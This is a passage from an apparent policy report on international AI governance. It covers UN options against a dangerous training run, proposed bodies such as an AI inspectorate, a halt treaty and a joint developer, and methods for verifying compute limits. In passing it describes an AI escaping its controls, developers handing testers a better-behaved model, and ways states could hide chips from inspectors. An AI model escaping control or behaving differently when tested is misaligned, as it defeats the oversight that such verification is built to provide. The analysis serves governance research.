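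China voted for the Panel and usually speaks on AI together with developing countries. Its ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke at the Dialogue on closing the gaps between countries, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). China is also founding a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. Supporting the UN has required little of Beijing so far, since neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a Chinese developer or discuss the Chinese army's use of AI.

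### A dangerous training run in a country with a veto

Suppose a developer in the United States begins training a new model, and an employee leaks test results suggesting that nobody will be able to control it. The US government lets the training continue, and other governments turn to the UN. The legal position would be the same if the developer were in China, because both countries are permanent members of the Security Council.

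The United States would first argue that its AI projects are a domestic matter. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. Other governments could reply that an AI system beyond anyone's control would not stay within American borders. That argument would justify the UN in debating the issue and making a recommendation, but not in ordering the United States to act.

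| UN body | Strongest step it could take | Would it bind the United States? | Could the United States block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Call for a halt or open treaty talks | No, unless the United States joins the treaty | No, it has one vote in 193 |
| Security Council | Order a halt and impose sanctions | Yes | Yes, with its veto |
| Secretary-General | Put the run before the Security Council and offer to mediate | No | Not the referral, but mediation needs its cooperation |
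| International Court of Justice | Rule in a case between states | Yes | Yes, by refusing to accept the court's jurisdiction |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Write technical standards for testing | No | Not alone, but it could ignore them |

**General Assembly.** The Assembly could act within days. Any nine members of the Security Council, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency session at 24 hours' notice. By a two-thirds majority, the Assembly could urge the United States to halt the run and recommend that other countries stop supplying the developer. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Five days later, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not comply.

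The Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice whether states must stop companies on their territory from endangering other countries. It asked a similar question about climate change in 2023, and about 28 months later the court answered that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. Such opinions are not binding, but they influence national courts and later treaties. An answer about AI would come too late for this training run but might affect the next one.

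Treaty talks are another slow option. In 2017, a conference convened by the Assembly adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with 122 states in favour. The treaty binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same defect.

The Security Council has 15 members. A binding decision needs nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. The Council would first have to find a threat to international peace. The Charter does not define such a threat, and the Council applied the term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014, so an uncontrollable AI system could probably qualify. The Council could then order a halt and require all countries to cut off chips, money or trade until the United States complied.

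The Council issued a similar order in July 2006, when it demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and it imposed sanctions that December. Iran went on enriching, so even a binding order may not stop a determined government. In the American case, the United States would veto any order, and under a 2022 rule the Assembly would then debate the veto within ten working days. The United States could not prevent the Council from discussing the matter, since vetoes do not apply to procedural votes.

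The Security Council might act against a training run if the developer were in a country without a veto, such as the United Arab Emirates, and the permanent members agreed that the run was dangerous. The Council would be most useful if the United States and China had already agreed on a limit on training. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. A similar resolution could apply the training limit to all 193 UN members at once, without waiting for each to ratify a treaty. Developers could then not escape the limit by renting chips in a country that had never agreed to it. But many governments would resent a rule that the two leading powers had written for everyone, and might enforce it half-heartedly.

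**Secretary-General.** The Secretary-General can act without a vote but cannot order anything. Article 99 lets him bring to the Council any matter he thinks may threaten peace. Guterres used it over the war in Gaza in December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. In the case of the training run, he could also speak to the president privately and offer a mediator, which might work if Washington wanted to pause without appearing to give in to a rival. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would handle the next such case.

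**Specialised agencies.** The ITU is the UN agency for telecommunications. Its treaties on radio frequencies bind its members, but its technical standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. It held a workshop on AI testing in July 2026 and could help define a common test for dangerous models, but it has no right to enter a data centre. Its constitution recognises each member's right to cut off private communications that appear dangerous to the state's security. A country could therefore block traffic from an AI developer, which might protect the country's networks but would not stop the developer from training its model.

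The new bodies would be of little help during the run. The Panel could publish a brief, but it summarises existing research and has no right to examine the model. The Dialogue meets only once a year. Only the US government, which temporarily held back Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, could reliably stop the run. Other UN members could make it politically damaging for Washington to refuse.

### Whether universal membership is worth the trouble

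An agreement on AI needs to include many more countries than the few that build frontier models. A developer under strict rules at home could move its training abroad, and an escaped AI agent could run on computers anywhere. People in countries without a frontier developer would share the danger, yet most of their governments do not belong to smaller groups such as the G7.

Wide membership can also make a limit easier to defend. Critics say that pacing would protect the leading companies, and politicians in Washington and Beijing suspect that it would help the other side. Both charges are harder to make against a rule that countries such as Kenya and Brazil helped to write. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) makes a related argument for the UN's legitimacy, but concedes that including everyone makes it difficult to agree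 on more than the minimum every country will accept. The four points from Geneva illustrate this difficulty.

Critics can argue that the Panel is too slow to keep up with AI. Twenty-one months passed between the Global Digital Compact and the Panel's first report. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 4.6 months, it grows about 24-fold in that time. Defenders can answer that governments spent most of those months setting up the Panel. Its members delivered the report less than five months after their appointment, whereas the IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment. The Panel can also issue briefs between its yearly reports, though these get less scientific scrutiny.

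This meets the need for evidence well, but not the need for decisions. Even if the second Dialogue succeeds, governments will not review its results until September 2027, and they would still have to negotiate any binding rule. The emergency session on Ukraine shows that governments can move much faster in a crisis, but an AI crisis might be the accident that the rule was meant to prevent.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, and disputes over the wording have worsened as climate policy has become more divisive. Bengio said that people who had seen these disputes advised the Panel to keep evidence and policy apart. The Panel's text does not need government approval, and its members make no recommendations. When a journalist objected that decades of describing climate change had not been enough, Bengio replied that the Dialogue exists to discuss policy and that scientists can campaign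 outside the Panel.

However, Oweke warns that this separation may lead governments to ignore findings they had no part in producing. The Panel also comes close to giving advice when it calls regular talks between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and a UN platform "one promising option" for hosting them. Officials in Washington who already think the UN is overreaching could read this as a UN body recommending the UN as host.

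Companies could also bias the Panel, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. But the Panel criticises the concentration of power in such firms and the lack of outside checks on their safety decisions, which it would be unlikely to do if those firms controlled it.

**American refusal.** A rule that the United States did not join would not cover most of the world's frontier computing power. Supporters of the UN can point out that American policy was different in 2024 and may change again, and that the current administration accepts some coordination on harms. These are reasons to keep the Dialogue going, but not to expect it to produce limits soon. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in July at which experts doubted that the General Assembly would produce much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. One expert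 said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing arrangements, like an orchestra's conductor, instead of creating new ones.

Technology companies attended the Geneva meeting, but only governments will negotiate the common understandings of 2027. Executives have had closer contact with national leaders elsewhere. In June, France invited the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to the G7 summit, where they discussed regulation over lunch. In July, the ITU helped launch a commission that includes heads of state and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline rather than the safety of frontier models.

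Companies do not need a vote for UN rules to apply to them, because governments can impose the rules through national law. A vote would also let companies help write their own limits. Their absence matters more for what the UN can learn about their models. According to the United Nations report, government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The Panel depends on the same published evidence, so it could miss a dangerous model until the company that built it, or a national regulator, disclosed the danger.

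## Proposals for a new international body

The UN's Panel and Dialogue cannot examine an unreleased model or stop a developer, so researchers, companies and governments have proposed new bodies that could. Some would have powers that no international organisation has today. Governments have started two new bodies since 2024, one led by China and the other made up mainly of the United States and its allies, but neither has authority over developers.

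*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts the proposals into seven models according to the body's job: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating national policies, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, running joint research, and sharing out benefits. The Panel does the first of these jobs and the Dialogue attempts the second. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies: an expert commission, an organisation that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a partnership that gives poorer countries access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. These jobs can conflict, since a partnership that spreads AI widely may also spread the abilities that an inspector is trying to contain.

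In *Beyond MAD?* (2018), Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy made an early proposal covering both private and state projects. They wanted a treaty that would make AGI a shared humanitarian goal under a special UN agency, and a global task force to monitor projects and enforce safety rules. A UN agency would still need access to companies' data centres, and later proposals differ mainly in how they would provide it.

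| Design | Who belongs | What it could order or inspect | Private and state-backed projects | Where it would probably break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the IAEA | Any state that signs | Inspects sites and reports breaches | Covers both, if states agree to include military work | The leading states exempt themselves |
| Certification of national regulators | States whose regulators pass an audit | Audits regulators, not developers | Covers civilian projects through national law | The United States and China are too big to shut out |
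| Shared laboratory, like CERN | States that pay for it | Directs only its own work | Leaves both free to continue | Companies outspend it |
| Treaty halting work towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then other states | Bans large training runs, limits research and monitors chips | Restricts both equally | A secret project, or methods that need few chips |
| Single developer with a monopoly | The states that found it, and later members | Runs the only permitted project | Closes or absorbs both | A major power stays out, or one member takes control |

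### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, had signed by the end of the month. By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Yicai reported.

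WAICO's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. No Western country has joined, and none is expected to, according to India's World, an Indian foreign affairs magazine. WAICO is independent of the UN, according to Caixin Global (2026), though Guterres attended the signing. He called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

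Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the founding agreement article by article. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI and is meant to help members find AI suppliers, train their people, develop open-source software, and align their rules and technical standards. WAICO's two organs, a Council of all the members and a Secretariat, have no right to enter data centres or demand companies' test results. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, had proposed a much stronger WAICO that would monitor compliance with safety standards, as the IAEA does for nuclear material.

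The Council tries to decide by consensus. If it cannot, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, at least 26 must attend, and if only 26 attend and all of them vote, 18 votes carry a decision. China has one vote and no veto. Its influence will come from hosting the organisation and from having far more advanced AI than any other member.

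Companies could also gain influence by funding WAICO. Member states pay annual contributions, but WAICO may also accept funds from corporations and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its work. A Chinese developer could therefore help fund the body that aligns technical standards among member states.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported, and the Russian government accepted it later that month, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. With those two, WAICO would still need one more. If it began with only three members, two would be enough to hold a meeting, and both would have to agree on any disputed question unless one abstained. Magliveras considers WAICO's future doubtful if membership then grows slowly. Any member may leave with a year's notice.

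Magliveras also thinks WAICO could write binding rules and influence the UN's discussions. It might, but China is the only member with developers near the frontier. A WAICO limit on training would restrain Chinese companies but not their American rivals, so Beijing has little reason to propose one there. On 9 November, China's foreign ministry said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South. This work could still make members more willing to accept limits on the most dangerous kind of AI.

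### The network of safety institutes

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each is represented by a government institute or office that tests AI or supports such testing. Kenya also belongs to WAICO, and China is not a member of the network.

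The institutes began with a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They examined its academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in several languages. In 2025 they moved on to AI agents, testing for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The main purpose of these exercises was to learn how to test. Two institutes can get different results from the same model if one gives it more time, better tools or clearer instructions. Governments that want a common limit on capability must first be able to get the same score for the same model.

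In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a new focus reflecting long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The new name probably makes it easier for the United States to stay, since it describes a technical service rather than a plan to restrain anyone.

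The network finished its first guidance document around the time it met in Seoul in July 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, AISI, explains that the document covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Canada's institute has separately argued that testers should publish their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards.

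*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, proposes turning such a network of AI safety institutes into a regulator. Developers above a compute threshold would face audits of their models, security and management, and the institutes could pause projects that posed unacceptable risks. Most of the institutes have no such power even in their own countries, where companies decide whether to give them access. The main exception is the European Commission's AI Office.

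The two bodies could also continue side by side. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI governance will consist of many overlapping institutions rather than one. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) compares a central body with separate ones. A central body has more political weight and leaves states less chance to choose the forum that suits them, but it can be slow, and hard to fix if governments design it badly. Separate bodies are adequate for sharing test methods but much less so for limiting training, because a developer could follow the rules of the more lenient body.

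### An inspectorate like the IAEA

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and Guterres supported the idea soon afterwards, as the Carnegie Endowment recounts. Their authority would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or compute. It would inspect those projects, require audits and restrict how widely developers could deploy their systems.

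The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has about 180 member states. One of its jobs is to check that countries with nuclear power do not divert material into weapons. A government declares its nuclear sites and how much material each holds. Inspectors then measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the declaration. If material is missing and the government cannot explain why, the agency's 35-member board can report the country to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot close a reactor or impose sanctions itself.

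This system applies to private and state operators in much the same way, because the government signs the agreement and its law then requires both to admit inspectors. An AI version could apply equally to SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and Huawei's in Inner Mongolia.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is in one respect a poor precedent for an AI inspectorate. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons without opening their weapons programmes to the IAEA, while the other members gave up such weapons and accepted inspections. A similar treaty for AI would send inspectors to countries such as Brazil and Kenya but exempt the United States and China, where nearly all the dangerous projects would be. An AI inspectorate would be worth having only if the United States and China accepted more intrusion than they ever have for nuclear weapons.

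Governments have also evaded or left the system. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA inspected its declared sites, and inspectors uncovered most of it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Other governments had time to respond but failed to prevent the test. They might have much less time with an AI developer that already had the chips and a nearly finished model, since it might need only weeks to complete the model.

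AI also has no material that inspectors can track as easily as uranium. Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied, so inspectors could find the original in place even after a theft. Most serious proposals for inspection therefore start by counting chips.

Building an inspectorate takes time. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. Inspections of all the nuclear material in a country became the norm only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Governments could move faster by starting with the existing AI safety institutes, but those institutes would first need a legal right of entry.

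### Certifying national regulators

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a less intrusive body in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify countries instead of licensing companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. To certify the United States or China, it would check whether the country had adequate rules for developers and enforced them. In civil aviation, a UN agency similarly audits how well governments oversee their airlines instead of inspecting every aircraft.

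Trade restrictions would enforce certification. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips. If a Gulf state let developers operate without safety rules, a company that moved there would lose its customers in certified countries and might be unable to buy new hardware. That would give the state a reason to adopt the rules and the company a reason to stay away until it did.

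The design suits private projects well, because a government already has power over companies on its territory and can keep their secrets from foreign inspectors. It constrains governments much less. Trager and his co-authors confine their plan to civilian AI, so an army could train a model that no commercial developer was allowed to train. A company that trained the same model for civilian and military customers would be hard to classify. A state that owned shares in its leading developer would be regulating its own investment, and an auditor would have to judge whether the regulator was independent enough to stop a project the government wanted.

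Trade limits would be hard to apply even if governments tried in good faith. A customs officer can tell where a car comes from, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. Cloud services are easier to identify, and a ban on these would probably achieve most of the intended effect.

The plan would fail if other countries depended too heavily on the uncertified country to shut it out. European companies depend on American cloud services and chips, and many countries rely on Chinese manufacturing. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, shutting it out might hurt members more than American developers, so members would be tempted to certify a weak regulator instead. Certification therefore seems to work best as a way to extend an agreement between Washington and Beijing to all other countries.

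### A shared laboratory like CERN

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, partly because none of them could afford the machines physicists wanted on its own. Its 25 member states contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN controls its own machines and experiments but has no power over physicists elsewhere.

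A "CERN for AI" can mean a laboratory that builds frontier models or one that studies how to make them safe. Ho and colleagues favour the second kind. Their AI Safety Project would give leading researchers large amounts of compute and access to the companies' most advanced models. It could spread the cost of work that benefits everyone but that no company has enough reason to fund. They warn that the project might draw safety researchers away from the developers that need them, and that companies might refuse to hand over their models.

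To build frontier models, governments would need to create a body with a budget many times larger than CERN's, which is roughly $1.5 billion a year. At about $31,000 for an H100, CERN's entire annual budget would buy some 48,000 chips, less than 3% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Private developers would still be free to outspend the larger body.

An AI laboratory modelled on CERN would also need different rules on openness. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work. These rules helped former enemies work together after the Second World War, and they suit particle physics, where published discoveries do not enable anyone to cause a catastrophe. Publishing the weights of a frontier model would let any competitor or criminal copy it. If the laboratory kept the weights secret, its members would have to decide which of their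 officials could see them.

These difficulties are manageable for safety research. The laboratory could publish methods for detecting deception in a model while keeping the models secure. Such a laboratory would not slow any competitor, but if Chinese and American researchers worked there together, each government would have advisers who had seen the same evidence of danger.

### A treaty to halt work towards superintelligence

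Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, later produced a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary.

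The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states, while a technical body coordinated the checks. Its limits would apply equally to companies and governments:

- A developer could freely train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would need approval, and inspectors would check that it used only permitted methods.
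- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations.

The limits are low. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as those for self-driving cars.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic common in training. A secret group of 16 running at half that speed could reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations in two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. Fifty such groups working together over the internet could in theory reach the upper limit in a month, although slow connections between them would make it take considerably longer.

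A limit on compute weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that once took 10^24 operations would take 10^22 after a little over four years, or after about two years if methods improved twice as fast. Home computers would eventually become dangerous, and people would not want inspectors in every home. The draft therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. Governments would look for breaches by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

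This part of the plan assumes that few people can do the research, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands. That was a better assumption in 2025 than in late 2026, when AI agents do a growing share of the leading companies' research. A government could keep its best-known scientists visibly idle and have agents do the work. Inspectors could still monitor the chips the agents need, but they would have to find out what the agents were doing as well as whether someone was training a new model.

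Scher and colleagues wanted AI development to stop before developers had trained a model that could largely automate AI research. After that point, they argued, governments would also have to restrict the use of existing models, which would require closer surveillance. They judged their plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. A treaty written now would probably need to go further.

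The enforcement measures begin with diplomacy and sanctions but also allow states to disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The United States and China could act together against a small country. If one of them cheated, the Council could hardly punish it, because that country would hold one of the two seats. The draft therefore supports separate monitoring by each country, and the real penalty for cheating would be that the other country stopped complying. But a leader who merely suspected a secret project might restart work at home, so a false suspicion could also end the treaty.

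The plan has other drawbacks, which Scher and colleagues concede. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency. Whether the drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how likely disaster is without a halt. Readers who accept MIRI's view of that danger should find the plan reasonable, but those who think, as Amodei does, that careful developers can keep the risk very small would see it as giving up most of the promise of AI to prevent a danger that pacing could handle.

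### A single developer with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would stop all other such projects, private or public, and share the benefits of its work fairly among themselves. Companies could still make AI for narrow purposes. Because MAGIC would have no competitors, it could spend as long as it needed on safety. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, add closed facilities, an isolated computer network and security clearances for staff.

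Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether states would agree to the ban and how they would enforce it. A similar plan for nuclear energy failed over those questions. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. No country could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. MAGIC would raise the same question of who goes first, because if American companies closed before Chinese ones, the United States would be giving up its lead and trusting China to follow.

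In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher who studies the long-term future, and Rose Hadshar look for a form of international body that Washington might accept. Their model is the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and a small group of other countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Members invested according to their expected use of the network, and voting power depended on investment. The American share, held by a private company called Comsat, was 61% at first. Intelsat launched a satellite within a year and left the hardest constitutional questions to later permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973 and reduced American control.

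An AGI project along these lines could start with a few allied governments and admit others later. The United States would keep most of the power at first, which makes the design more realistic than a body in which every country has one vote. Its partners would get a share of the benefits and some say in decisions, so they would have less to fear from it than from a purely American project. Comsat is also a precedent for a private company taking part on a government's behalf. OpenAI or Anthropic might build the system under contract, though they could no longer decide alone what to build.

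The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. This did little harm, since two satellite networks can operate side by side. But two AGI projects would be in a race if each believed that the first to finish would gain permanent control.

### Whether a joint project ends the race

A joint project ends the race only if the important competitors join it or stop. Otherwise, its effect depends on which projects merge. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. In this model, if three completely hostile projects have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the leader is 0.1 ahead and the risk of disaster is 90%. If the top two merge and are no more capable together than the better one was alone, the lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%.

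If the lower two merge instead, and pooling their chips and staff raises them to 0.88, the lead shrinks to 0.02 and the risk rises to 98%. A frontier laboratory founded by countries that are now behind could have this effect. Its members might have good reasons to create it, such as not depending on American companies, but it would add a close competitor.

An American-led project without China is more like the first merger, since it would join companies near the top and might widen their lead over the rest. But a bigger lead can make a hostile rival more desperate, and Beijing would see the other side's companies and governments combining against it. Offering China a share of the benefits, or a date when it could join, might reduce the hostility if Beijing believed the offer.

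Members of a joint project may also keep competing inside it. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a contractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company founded by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they became the basis of the country's nuclear weapons programme. Researchers who left MAGIC would still know its training methods, even if they could not take the model weights. A government planning to break away could send its best people to learn those methods before it left.

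### Who would restrain the body

MAGIC's monopoly would remove the check that competing developers now provide on each other, and staff who objected to its decisions would have no rival to join. It would employ most of the people able to judge its work, and outsiders would have no comparable model to test its own against.

Scher and colleagues address a related worry, that tracking chips and researchers under their treaty could help authoritarian governments. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This is a good argument for a halt, under which nobody would control such a system. It is a weaker argument for a joint developer, which would eventually build the system and have to decide whose orders it followed. If votes were divided as in Intelsat's early years, one government could block any decision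 and would need few other votes to pass one.

Separating the international project that builds AI from the body that inspects it would be a sensible start. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974, after years of complaints that the two jobs conflicted. An AI inspectorate with its own staff and budget could report to all member states, including those with few votes in the project.

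Voting rules can favour caution, for instance by letting a small minority halt a training run and requiring a large majority to resume it. But a member with a secret project at home could then halt the run to catch up. Requiring members who seek a halt to give evidence to the inspectors, and ending the halt after a few months unless members vote to extend it, would limit this abuse but make the system somewhat less safe.

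Courts would by default offer little protection to people harmed by a joint AI developer, because international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. When victims sued in New York, American courts dismissed the case because the UN was immune. The developer's founding treaty could waive immunity for serious accidents and set aside money for compensation, though neither would help after an irreversible loss of control.

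The country hosting the project's computers could also seize them by force. Egypt took over the Suez Canal in 1956 from a company owned mostly by French and British investors, and in the end it kept the canal. Members could encrypt the model's weights so that nobody could run them without keys from several governments. They could also divide the chips between two countries so that neither could continue the project alone. These measures would make a seizure less useful, but they would have to withstand the host's intelligence services and, eventually, a model capable of helping those services.

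## Checking whether rivals keep an agreement

An inspectorate, a treaty and a speed limit between companies all depend on verification, and how hard that is depends on the promise.

If the United States and China promised to report serious AI incidents, checking compliance would require finding an incident that went unreported. Counting chips would not help with this. The victim of an intrusion may notice it, but if an AI escaped its controls and stayed inside the developer's own network, the only traces would be in the developer's logs and its employees' memories.

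A promise to test models before release is easier to check in one way, because outsiders can try a released model themselves. But they also need to know that the company ran the required tests on the same model it released. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that trying public products reveals nothing about models that a company or an army uses in private. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers and give them a better-behaved model.

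A limit on training is hardest to check, because inspectors have to establish that something did not happen anywhere. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions:

1. Did the chips in known data centres do the work that their owners declared?
2. Did that work obey the rules?
3. Did the same chips also do undeclared work?
4. Does anyone have data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that they did not declare?

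A party that wants to cheat will look for what inspectors are worst at checking, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest part. If the agreement limits speed, inspectors must also check timing. To verify a 90-day wait, they must know when a company finished a model and what its staff used it for afterwards.

### What each method can find

The 2024 paper *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by the cooperation they need, according to a summary of the paper. States can use some methods alone, while others require access to a site or an agreement about the hardware. The table covers the main methods.

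| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply records | Chips that disappear after manufacture | Older or smuggled chips, and what any chip computes | Who owns how many chips | Sellers have records, which states would need to pool and check |
| Satellite images and power data | Large buildings, cooling equipment and electricity use | Disguised or scattered sites | Little | In use |
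| Data-centre inspections | The number and type of chips, and hidden rooms | What the chips compute | Layout and equipment | Feasible if governments grant entry |
| Devices in or beside chips | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Sites without the devices | Model weights and code, if the devices are insecure | Partly available, but not yet secure against states |
| Embedded evaluators | Breaches inside a company | Projects hidden from them | Research methods and plans | In use, with the company's consent |
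| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that enough staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Whatever staff reveal | Usable, with unknown reliability |
| Intelligence services | Possibly any breach, without consent | Impossible to know from outside | Far more than the agreement requires | In use, with secret results |

### Finding the chips

Most verification plans start with chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, predicts that more capable AI systems will need more computing power. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, suggest requiring the leading chipmakers to hand over their production and sales records, then comparing these with the chips in declared projects.

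Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. Inspectors who ask to see 300 chips, chosen at random, have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. Sampling works less well for chips sold before anyone kept a register, and it cannot find chips that were never declared.

*Plan A*, a roadmap for an agreement between the United States and China, aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the world had the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100s, the untracked 1.5% would be 150,000, nearly twice the estimated capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan, a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. A project that falls behind would not win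 the race, but it could still build a model that escapes control.

Phones and home computers are a smaller worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all such devices in the world. No government could gather that many in secret, though this safety margin would shrink if consumer hardware became much more plentiful.

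Satellites can photograph data centres without the owner's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats these images as a form of independent verification, since public information about data centres is often incomplete. The images are better for finding a site than for measuring its capacity. When Epoch AI used cooling equipment to estimate Horinger's capacity, the top of its range was almost four times the bottom. Inspectors could not enforce a limit on the number of chips with such an imprecise estimate, but they could use it to decide which building to visit. Electricity records help in the same way, although factories and ordinary data centres use a lot of power too.

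Hiding a site from satellites can expose it to other methods of detection. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre. A government might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and that company's staff could reveal the project.

Once inside a building, inspectors can count chips, check their identities and install cameras that show if anyone has tampered with them. Baker and colleagues also borrow a practice from the IAEA, whose staff compare a facility with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the agency's tools one by one with what AI would need. The comparison is weakest for monitoring what the chips are doing, because an inspector standing beside a rack cannot see whether they are answering customers' questions or training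 a new model.

### Watching what the chips do

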